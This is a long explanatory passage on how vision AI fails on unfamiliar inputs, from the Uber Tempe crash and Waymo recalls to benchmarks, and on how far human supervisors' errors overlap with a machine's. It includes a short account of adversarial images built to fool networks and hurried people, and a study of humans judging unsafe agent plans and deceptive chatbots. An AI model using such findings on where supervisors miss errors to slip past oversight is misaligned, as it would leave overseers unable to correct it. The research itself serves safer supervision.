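Some networks can also be very confident about strange inputs for a mathematical reason. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a common type of network whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the scores change in a straight line as the input changes. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually enters a region with no outer edge, where the gap between the top score and the others almost always keeps growing with distance. If the gap in the sofa example doubled from 4 to 8, the confidence would rise from 95% to 99.9%.

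This theorem applies less directly to images than it may seem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data and confidence cannot rise without limit. Confidence can still be much too high. Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to give low confidence on images unlike the training data, concentrating on the points where its confidence was highest. This worked surprisingly well without making ordinary classification worse.

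### Lost tracking history

A car must also predict where objects will go, and it can lose information it needs when it reclassifies an object. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found an example in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of its class, which for a vehicle was to continue along its lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static.

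The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then switched between the two several times before settling on "bicycle" for a while. It never labelled her a pedestrian. After most of these changes, it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

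Each time the software relabeled the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, which would have been useful under any label. Unlike a forced-choice classifier, the software had a category for objects it couldn't identify, but its designers had given that category a poor rule for predicting movement. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

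### Unusual views

Image classifiers did very poorly in early tests on unusual views. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on computer-generated images of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. The classifier was right about 83% of the time when the objects appeared in common views, but its median accuracy was 3.09% when the researchers placed and rotated them at random. Turning an object by about ten degrees could cause an error. Distance also made the task harder, since many of the random positions were far from the camera and most of the correct answers came from closer ones. Training on the views that had caused errors did not help much with other objects of the same class.

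*ObjectNet*, a set of photographs from the following year, varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints at random. Recognition systems performed 40–45% worse on it than on other tests. The gap has since narrowed considerably. In *DINOv3*'s (2025) comparison, the best system scored 80.2% on ObjectNet and 89.3% on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which researchers usually train and test classifiers. But a good ImageNet score does not guarantee a good ObjectNet score. Two systems with similar ImageNet scores, 88.0% and 88.4%, scored 68.4% and 79.0% on ObjectNet.

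In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and five vision networks to choose between two labels for each object. The networks averaged 99.6% accuracy on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects. The networks labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks.

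About half of the rotated images were chosen because another network had failed on them, which biased the test against machines. On the other half, the best of the five networks scored 82%, still well below people. Vision-language models ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so at least one kind of system had almost closed the gap with people by 2024.

Tests from 2026 involve more than naming what is in an image. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to recognise a place they had already seen. GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the viewpoint stayed the same, but was right only 31% of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more (chance was 25%). When the wrong answers were less similar to the right one, its score rose to 55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%. These models evidently encode a place's layout, but only coarsely. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026)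 found that many models could read an image of text both upright and upside down, but could almost never predict from the upright image how it would read when turned upside down.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into a whole. On the same 60 items, people averaged about 67%, while none of three vision-language models exceeded 30%. That comparison involved only seven people. On one family of tasks in the wider test, however, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%.

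### Corrupted images

Researchers have studied noise, blur and bad weather for longer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, and found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet, an early deep network, and the much more accurate ResNet family. Models have improved since then. *DINOv3* reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for the DINOv3 model, against 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2.

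Vision-language models now tolerate most mild image corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 133 types and severities of corruption. On a visual question-answering test, roughly 65–90% of the mild corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than one percentage point. The effects of the rest are harder to predict. Making an image much darker lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass blur, which slightly scrambles neighbouring pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions did.

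Geometric distortion and changes to resolution caused the largest drops, of up to 34 points. The damage is greater than it sounds because the models can answer many of the questions without the image. The model that dropped 34 points had scored only 48 points higher with the image than without it, so the corruption removed about 70% of that benefit.

A supervisor cannot rely on how bad an image looks to predict when such a model will fail. A driver may reasonably watch a camera system more closely in fog, but this research suggests that it will also sometimes fail when the image looks almost normal.

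### Detecting novelty

A system that could recognise an input as unfamiliar could ask for help or slow down. Engineers try to detect unfamiliar inputs in four main ways.

The simplest check is to distrust answers with low confidence. Alcorn and colleagues found that confidence was somewhat informative, typically 0.41 when the classifier was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. But the classifier also gave their 30 objects 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. The sofa in the worked example would pass any check that accepts 95% confidence.

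Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure distance in feature space. A network's inner layers convert each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and images with similar features lie close together. An input far from all the training examples is probably unfamiliar. Success is usually measured by AUROC, which *Combine and Conquer* (2024) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

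Results depend heavily on how strange the unfamiliar inputs are. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes the usual division into near and far, based on how similar in meaning the new images are to the familiar ones. Xu and colleagues instead based near and far on human accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, *OODD* (2025) reports that using distance to the nearest neighbours to detect far inputs gave an AUROC of 82.4%. Its own method, which builds up a dictionary of features while in use, reached 93.6%. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and 2.2.

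*Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports a detection score of 99.4% on far inputs, or a d′ of about 3.6, with ImageNet as the familiar set. The far inputs were pictures of textures and handwritten digits, which hardly anyone would confuse with photographs of objects. Near inputs are harder to detect because their scores overlap considerably with those of familiar inputs.

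Even the 99.4% detector would raise many false alarms on a road. When it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it wrongly accepts only 2.4% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of every 100,000 scenes were unfamiliar, it would flag about 98 of them, but it would also flag 5% of the 99,900 familiar scenes, or 4,995, so only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine.

Researchers also disagree about what such a detector should flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark for comparing methods, criticises a rival for favouring detectors that flag corrupted pictures of known objects. Flagging a blurred picture of a dog is a mistake if the aim is to find unknown categories, since the picture still shows a dog, but it may be right if the aim is to predict when the classifier will fail.

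A third approach is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works only if they fail differently. In Ollikka's test, the five networks averaged 80% accuracy on rotated images that a sixth network had classified correctly, but 54% on those it had got wrong. Networks with different designs and training sets therefore shared many weaknesses. Alcorn and colleagues found that more than 99% of the views that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers. That figure overstates the similarity, since a classifier that gets nearly all random views wrong will get nearly all of these wrong too. Classifiers that are all wrong may also give different labels, and their disagreement would then still be a useful warning.

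The fourth approach is general obstacle detection, which looks for anything solid without first identifying it. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Driscoll (2019) argued that a car needs only two classes, one for things that would be dangerous to hit and one for things that would not, such as snow and plastic bags. The Uber case gives this some support. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her at 5.2 seconds. The car was then about 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 40 metres within its own braking limits.

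Two classes would not be enough for moving objects, because a car must also estimate where they are going. Alcorn and colleagues similarly argue that a car needs to work out at least some properties of an unknown object rather than just reject it. False alarms are also a problem, as with the radar reflections from the hedge in Taiwan. Driscoll himself doubted that automated systems could deal with snow.

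Camera systems can also be used to detect unknown objects. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, compared eight methods that mark the unusual parts of a road scene, which could direct a driver's attention to them. They report that the methods transfer well to road scenes, but the scenes they used were synthetic. Test sets also differ in what they treat as unusual. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, notes that some supposed anomalies, such as children and bicycles, may be common in traffic.

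A search for strange objects will miss some kinds of novelty. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not reliably recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. A closed lane may be empty, so the car has to interpret the signs and cones rather than detect an obstacle.

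### The same error in every copy

A neural network performs the same calculation on the ten-thousandth image as on the first, unaffected by fatigue or stress. But every car running the same software also has the same weaknesses. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to the US road safety regulator, all the recalled vehicles had the fault. Uber's other test cars of the same model were also running the same system as the one in the Tempe crash.

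If 1,000 drivers each meet an unfamiliar road layout, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it, about ten will misread it. Now suppose that 1,000 cars share one program, and there is a 1% chance that its training has left it unable to read that layout. The expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no car makes the error and a 1% chance that all of them do.

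Real fleets and drivers fall between these extremes. Light, distance and angle vary, so identical software may handle one construction zone and fail at the next. Drivers share expectations, such as that nobody will be walking on a motorway, but they differ in experience and in what they happen to be looking at, and copies of one program do not differ in these ways.

Because its cars run identical software, Waymo can also correct them all with one update, which is impossible with human drivers. But the update still has to work on cases that the engineers did not foresee. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. Cars had again entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

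## Do people and machines get the same things wrong?

Copies of one program share weaknesses, so a second copy is little help in catching the first one's errors. A person is a better check if people make mistakes on different inputs. Researchers have tested this by giving the same images to people and neural networks and calculating error consistency, κ, which is zero when two observers err independently.

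### The 2020 experiments

Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to human and machine vision in 2020, using people's answers from an earlier experiment. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images, and the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters that respond to local patterns.

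The images were of three unusual kinds, and ten people viewed each kind. The 1,280 cue-conflict images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and an answer counted as correct only if it named the shape. The 160 edge images looked like line drawings, and the 160 silhouettes were object outlines filled with solid black.

On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. Newer networks did no better than AlexNet, a 2012 network that scored 0.08. κ between people and networks was also close to zero on the edge images. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks made errors more like people's.

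The networks agreed with each other more than people did on all three kinds of image. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 differ in design and depth (121 layers versus 18), yet κ between them reached 0.79. On cue-conflict images, even CORnet-S, which has feedback loops and is modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.71 with ResNet-50 and 0.07 with people.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably recognise objects in different ways. That would be encouraging for supervision, since it suggests that a person's errors are almost independent of the network's, but the cue-conflict result is weaker evidence than it looks. People named the shape about 78% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 18% of the time. With accuracies that far apart, κ cannot exceed about 0.12, even if the network misses every image the person misses. The measured value of 0.07 is more than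 half the maximum.

Cue-conflict images also test preference as much as ability. A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant has recognised something in the image, and its answer counts as wrong only because the researchers chose shape as the right answer. Training can change this preference. In the same study, a network trained on images with altered textures chose shape in 81% of its decisions between shape and texture, compared with about 21% for ResNet-50, and its κ with people rose to 0.20.

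### Larger training sets

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger experiment. It compared 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of images with the answers of 52 models. Five sets each used a single alteration, such as turning photographs into sketches or silhouettes. The other twelve mostly used distortions of increasing strength, such as noise, blur and reduced contrast.

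By then the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. Their errors had become more human-like on only five: sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue-conflict images and blurred images. On these sets, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and models trained on very large datasets came closest to people. On sketches, a few of these large-dataset models agreed more with people than with standard networks, which the researchers had not seen in any model before. On the other twelve sets, models that handled the distortions better did not make more human-like errors.

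Part of this contrast comes from how κ is calculated. On the five sets, people were more accurate than the models, so better models came closer to human accuracy, which raised the maximum possible κ. On the other twelve, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement widened the difference in accuracy and lowered the maximum. Klein and colleagues warn that a network may score as less human-like only because it is more accurate than people.

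CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web, made the errors most like people's. Geirhos and colleagues tested several possible reasons. The number of images was probably not the reason, since a model called Noisy Student had trained on 300 million and its errors were much less like people's. Better labels did not seem to explain it either, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with CLIP's labels was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did very poorly on distorted images, so the method seems to work well only with a suitable model design.

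They also asked why networks agree so much with each other. One possibility is that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on versions of the photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings.

| Test images | κ with a different design, same training images | κ with the same design, different training images |
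|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue conflict | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Sharing training images mattered more than sharing a design on every set, though only slightly for silhouettes. Some of the drop on repainted photographs may come from unequal accuracy, since only one of the two networks had been trained on such pictures. Still, the general pattern suggests that people and networks err differently partly because people do not learn to see from a fixed collection of labelled photographs.

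Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. People still agreed with each other more than with models, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models may be due to chance. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough errors to compare. The edge and silhouette tests of 2020 used only 160 images each. If the interval for a single pair of observers spans about 0.2 with 400 images, it would span about 0.3 with 160.

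Another weakness of the 2021 distortions as a test of novelty is that they may no longer be new to the models. Web image collections include many blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* therefore used six highly artificial distortions that a model is unlikely to have encountered. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments.

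The best models were much more accurate than older ones and matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but κ between people and models was about the same, so the models' errors had not become more like people's. People still outperformed every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the image into bent vertical lines. A supervisor may therefore still catch some errors made by a system that is more accurate overall.

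### Errors under mild and strong distortion

An average over all distortions can hide large differences between easy and hard images. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues reanalysed much of the 2021 data using their scale of human difficulty. They compared 31 models with people in the scale's two middle regimes, near and far, where people were less accurate than usual but still did better than guessing.

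Xu and colleagues first measured how well people agree with each other. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images, and conditions of similar difficulty produced similar confusions even when the distortions looked very different. Under strong distortion, errors varied more from person to person. The researchers therefore divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same condition. No model scored close to 1, which would mean that its errors resembled a person's as much as another person's do.

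Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like in this study. Most were versions of CLIP, which measures how well a piece of text matches an image. They are much simpler than current models that can discuss a picture, so the result may not apply to those.

The order of the other models depended on the strength of the distortion. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can relate each patch to all the others. Under strong distortion, the transformers were closer, and about level with the vision-language models. Convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise.

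Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape fairly intact, so a network that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape often reach the same answer. Strong distortion destroys fine texture first, which would hurt convolutional networks most. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The models also differed in their training data, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of design and training. Unequal accuracy may also contribute, since a network that gets almost everything wrong cannot have a high κ with a person who does not.

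A supervisor therefore needs more than one measurement of κ. If a person's errors are largely independent of a camera system's in light fog, the two might share more or fewer errors in thick fog, depending on the type of network. The person would also make more errors in thick fog.

### Shared wrong answers

Misclassification agreement is how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It matters for supervision because a shared wrong answer gives the supervisor no warning.

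In the earlier worked example, the person and the AI are each wrong on 20% of items, and both are wrong on 12%. Out of every 20 AI errors, the person is right about 8 and sees that the AI's answer is different. What happens with the other 12 depends on the labels. If the two wrong answers match in 9 of these cases, the person sees a disagreement on 11 of the 20 errors, and 9 pass without any warning. If they match in only 3, the person sees a disagreement on 17, and 3 pass without warning. κ is 0.5 in both cases. (Noticing a disagreement doesn't guarantee a correction, since a person who is also wrong still has to find the right answer.)

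Xu and colleagues found that mild distortions often point several people towards the same wrong answer, which they call a "false lead". Some of these false leads also mislead models. Under mild distortion, several models matched people's wrong labels almost as often as people matched each other's. The overlap was particularly strong under mild noise, where convolutional networks tended to fail on the same images as people and give the same wrong labels.

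Agreement on wrong labels was lower under strong distortion. When contrast was very low, people largely failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers, and models showed a similar pattern. A supervisor checking such images would often be wrong when the AI was wrong, but the difference between their answers would be a reason to look again. Mild distortions cause fewer errors, but a larger share of the joint errors may go unnoticed.

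An attacker can also create misleading cues deliberately. Adversarial images are pictures altered, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such alterations affect people. They designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, and added a stage to the networks that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

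In the most informative test, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, after the researchers had altered the picture so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the label that the alteration was meant to suggest more often than chance would predict, and they did so with all three pairs of labels (cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage). If the alterations had merely made the pictures harder to see, people would have had no reason to prefer that label.

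In another test, people could choose the correct label. They made more mistakes on altered pictures than on pictures with the same alteration added upside down, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. The upside-down alteration degraded the pictures about as much as the upright one, but it changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

People could see the alterations, which generally did not change what they called the object when there was no time limit. In the test with two wrong labels, the bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest ones. Elsayed and colleagues do not conclude that people with plenty of time are safe. Such people may be more resistant to adversarial images in general, or only to alterations designed for networks that work differently from the brain.

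This experiment suggests that a hurried supervisor is a weaker safeguard against deliberate manipulation than one who has time to look carefully. It does not measure how often ordinary novelty on the road, which is not designed to fool anyone, happens to mislead people and machines in the same way.

### Unusual views and viewing time

Viewing time also matters when objects are seen from unusual angles. Ollikka and colleagues showed 24 people the same rotated objects as their networks, with the same two labels to choose from. Half of the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering pattern then replaced the image, probably interrupting the brain's later processing of it. Afterwards, everyone saw the same images again with no time limit.

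| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |

People who saw the rotated objects for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks. Unequal accuracy therefore cannot explain a low κ between people and networks, which makes this error comparison more convincing than the 2020 cue-conflict result. The researchers combined the answers of people in groups of three, so that each group covered every rotated image. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's.

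Some of the objects show how different the errors were. Most people recognised a stretcher even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds, but the networks mistook it for a matchstick. The networks recognised rotated jellyfish, which people struggled with, perhaps because the outline and colour also suit a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues think that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. They inferred this from looking through examples and did not test it by changing structure and detail separately.

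The choice of images, almost half of which had fooled another network, may exaggerate the difference. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how strongly such a choice can affect a comparison. In an earlier experiment, Ullman and others cropped or blurred pictures in small steps until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last step lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but machines' accuracy by only 14. They inferred that people use features that machines do not. But when other researchers used a machine to choose the pictures, the machine's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's fell only a little. Similarly, choosing images that fool one network tends to add errors that other networks share and people do not.

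The effect of viewing time does not depend on this choice, because the same people saw the same images under both conditions. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average and made almost no errors. A person who looked at these objects for that long could have corrected nearly all of the networks' mistakes. Their earlier, brief look at the images may have helped them a little, but the researchers expected this effect to be negligible.

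People seem to use the extra time to work out what they are seeing. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites an older finding that the time people need to recognise an object grows in proportion to its angle from upright. A standard network spends the same amount of computation on every image, however difficult. The paper hypothesises that feedback loops in the brain carry out the extra processing. Even if this is right, adding loops to a network is not enough to make it err like a person, since CORnet-S has them and behaved like an ordinary network in the 2020 study.

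### From laboratory images to supervised driving

Most of these experiments deliberately kept viewing times short. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues limited people to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with standard networks fair, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. Their results are therefore most relevant to a supervisor who glances at something once. A radiologist can study a scan for minutes and should make fewer errors, including fewer of those that the AI also makes. A driver has much less time. At the speed of the Tesla in the Taiwan crash, a car travels about sixty metres in the two seconds that people spent on a rotated object.

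The experiments also involved few people. Xu and colleagues had answers from only four people for each condition. Vision researchers often prefer to test a few people on many images because this measures each person precisely, but it is a poor way to find out how much people differ. Several of the experiments recruited students, while supervisors differ in age, training and tiredness. If some supervisors share many more errors with a system than others do, an average κ will not identify them.

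None of the tests used road scenes. People saw still pictures, usually of a single object, and the researchers had decided in advance which label was correct. People also had to choose a label even if they had no idea, whereas a supervisor could say "I don't know what that is" and slow down. The most recent models in these experiments date from about 2024, and newer models may have a different pattern of errors.

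These experiments differ most from real supervision in that every participant was looking at the screen and knew an object was about to appear. The results therefore concern misclassification by attentive people. They do not cover radiologists who look straight at an image of a gorilla in a scan without noticing it, or drivers who brake late because they did not expect an obstacle. People could fail in these ways in the same situations where a machine fails, as may happen with pedestrians on motorways, even if their errors on sketches and silhouettes are completely independent of the machine's.

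## How does error correlation change what a human supervisor is worth?

The image experiments show how far people's errors overlap with a machine's, but not how many of the machine's errors a person could correct. That number is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors on which the supervisor's own judgement is right. In the joint-outcome table, the AI is wrong in cells b and d, and the human is right in only one of them, b:

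catch rate = b / (b + d)

The catch rate is an upper limit on real corrections, because a supervisor may also look away, respond too late or defer to the AI.

### Catch rate, opportunity and risk

Suppose that an AI is wrong on 10% of novel items and its supervisor on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of items. Correlation adds φ multiplied by the standard deviations of the two right-or-wrong scores. The standard deviation of such a score is the square root of the error rate times the accuracy, which is 0.3 for the AI and 0.4 for the human. So:

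both wrong = 2% + 12% × φ

Dividing this by the AI's 10% error rate gives the share of AI errors where the supervisor would also be wrong. The rest is the catch rate.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 18.0% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 56% | 32% |
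| Accuracy of a perfect chooser | 98.0% | 95.6% | 93.2% |

The supervisor is right on 80% of items in every column, but catches 80% of the AI's errors in the first column and 32% in the last. Here, a φ of 0.4 corresponds to a κ of 0.37, within the range the LAION-C benchmark reported for people and vision models. At these error rates, φ cannot exceed about 0.67. At that maximum, the supervisor is wrong on every item the AI gets wrong, and so catches none of its errors.

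A less accurate supervisor may therefore catch more AI errors. Someone who is wrong on 40% of items, independently of the AI, would catch 60% of its errors, nearly twice as many as the more accurate supervisor with a φ of 0.4. However, this person would be wrong and the AI right on 36% of all items, compared with 13.2% for the more accurate supervisor.

The same φ lowers the catch rate more when the AI's errors are rare, because a few extra joint errors are a large share of a small total. With a φ of 0.2 and the same supervisor, the catch rate is 56% if the AI is wrong on 10% of items, but 24% if it is wrong on 2%. φ may change as an AI improves, but if it stays the same, the supervisor catches a shrinking share of the AI's errors.

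The terms opportunity and risk come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which also considers an imaginary perfect chooser who picks the right answer whenever either the human or the AI has it. The chooser's accuracy is a + b + c, the AI's is a + c and the human's is a + b. The chooser therefore beats the AI by b, the opportunity, and beats the human by c, the risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of b and c. In the example the AI is more accurate, so the gain is the opportunity, which falls from 8 percentage points to 3.2.

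No real supervisor chooses perfectly. If a supervisor always replaced the AI's answer with their own, the system would be 80% accurate whatever the value of φ, ten points below the AI alone. To raise accuracy, the supervisor has to override the AI more readily when it is wrong than when it is right. With independent errors, the risk cell is 2.25 times the size of the opportunity cell, so the supervisor must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override on items in the opportunity cell. With a φ of 0.4, this ratio rises to about 4.1, because correlation shrinks both cells by the same number of points and the opportunity cell, being smaller, loses a larger share.

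A supervisor who overrides the AI on every disagreement can reduce harm even while lowering accuracy. With a φ of 0.4, the supervisor corrects an AI error in 3.2% of cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 13.2%. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless override, this still reduces harm overall, since ten times 3.2 is well above 13.2.

Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on text rather than images. They paid 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive, and took the most common answer among three people for each item. The groups of three were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the group was right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy.

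The committees caught 36.7% of Sonnet's errors. If the errors had been independent, they would have caught 62.5%, the same as their overall accuracy. Even so, people were a better check than another model. Error correlation (φ) averaged 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On items held back for testing, a perfect chooser between people and one model would have scored 78.1–79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one between the two models.

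These opportunities may be larger than usual, because the researchers picked tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. They were also hard to exploit. The researchers tested automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

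### Shared difficulty

Errors can correlate because the same items are hard for both observers, and this alone can lower the catch rate considerably. Suppose half of the items are easy and half are hard, and each observer independently gets 2% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Each observer is then wrong on 21% of all items. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%, of items. They are actually both wrong on 8.0%, the average of 0.02² and 0.40².

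The supervisor in this example catches 62% of the AI's errors instead of 79%, because about 95% of those errors are on hard items, where the supervisor is right only 60% of the time. The error correlation φ is 0.22 across all the items but zero within each half. Analysing the hard items separately therefore removes the correlation but doesn't make the supervisor any better at catching errors on them.

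Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. For critical systems, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and using the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The method would greatly improve reliability if the versions failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development does not guarantee this. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion of their programs would fail on each input. That proportion measures the input's difficulty. If two programs are drawn at random from the population, the chance that both fail on a given input is the square of its difficulty. Averaging over inputs gives:

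both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average pair of programs therefore fails independently only if every input is equally hard. In the example above, difficulty is 0.19 above or below its average of 0.21, so its variance is 0.19², or 3.6%. This equals the excess of the joint failure rate over the 4.4% expected under independence. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. If both coins have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and each condition is equally likely, both show tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

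Small variations in difficulty between inputs matter greatly when failures are rare. In one hypothetical case, each program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Bringing the majority's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under the model in which difficulty varies. On inputs that more than half of the population of programs gets wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to fail. Adding human reviewers who vote on an AI's output would also make the majority more likely to be wrong if most people would misjudge that output.

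Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

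The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But in 1,255 test cases, more than one program failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two of the cases, eight programs failed together. Contact between classmates is unlikely to explain this, since the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

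Some of the shared failures happened because different programmers made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Another mistake, in how to compare angles, appeared in four programs but made two or more fail together only eight times. A shared fault doesn't always produce shared failures, which is a reason to measure φ from outcomes instead of inferring it from how two observers work.

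Programmers drawn from one population find the same inputs hard. A person and a machine may not. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, adapted the software model to breast-cancer screening, in which a program marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. For the task of noticing a cancer, they replaced the variance with a covariance:

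both miss = (program's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance of the two difficulties

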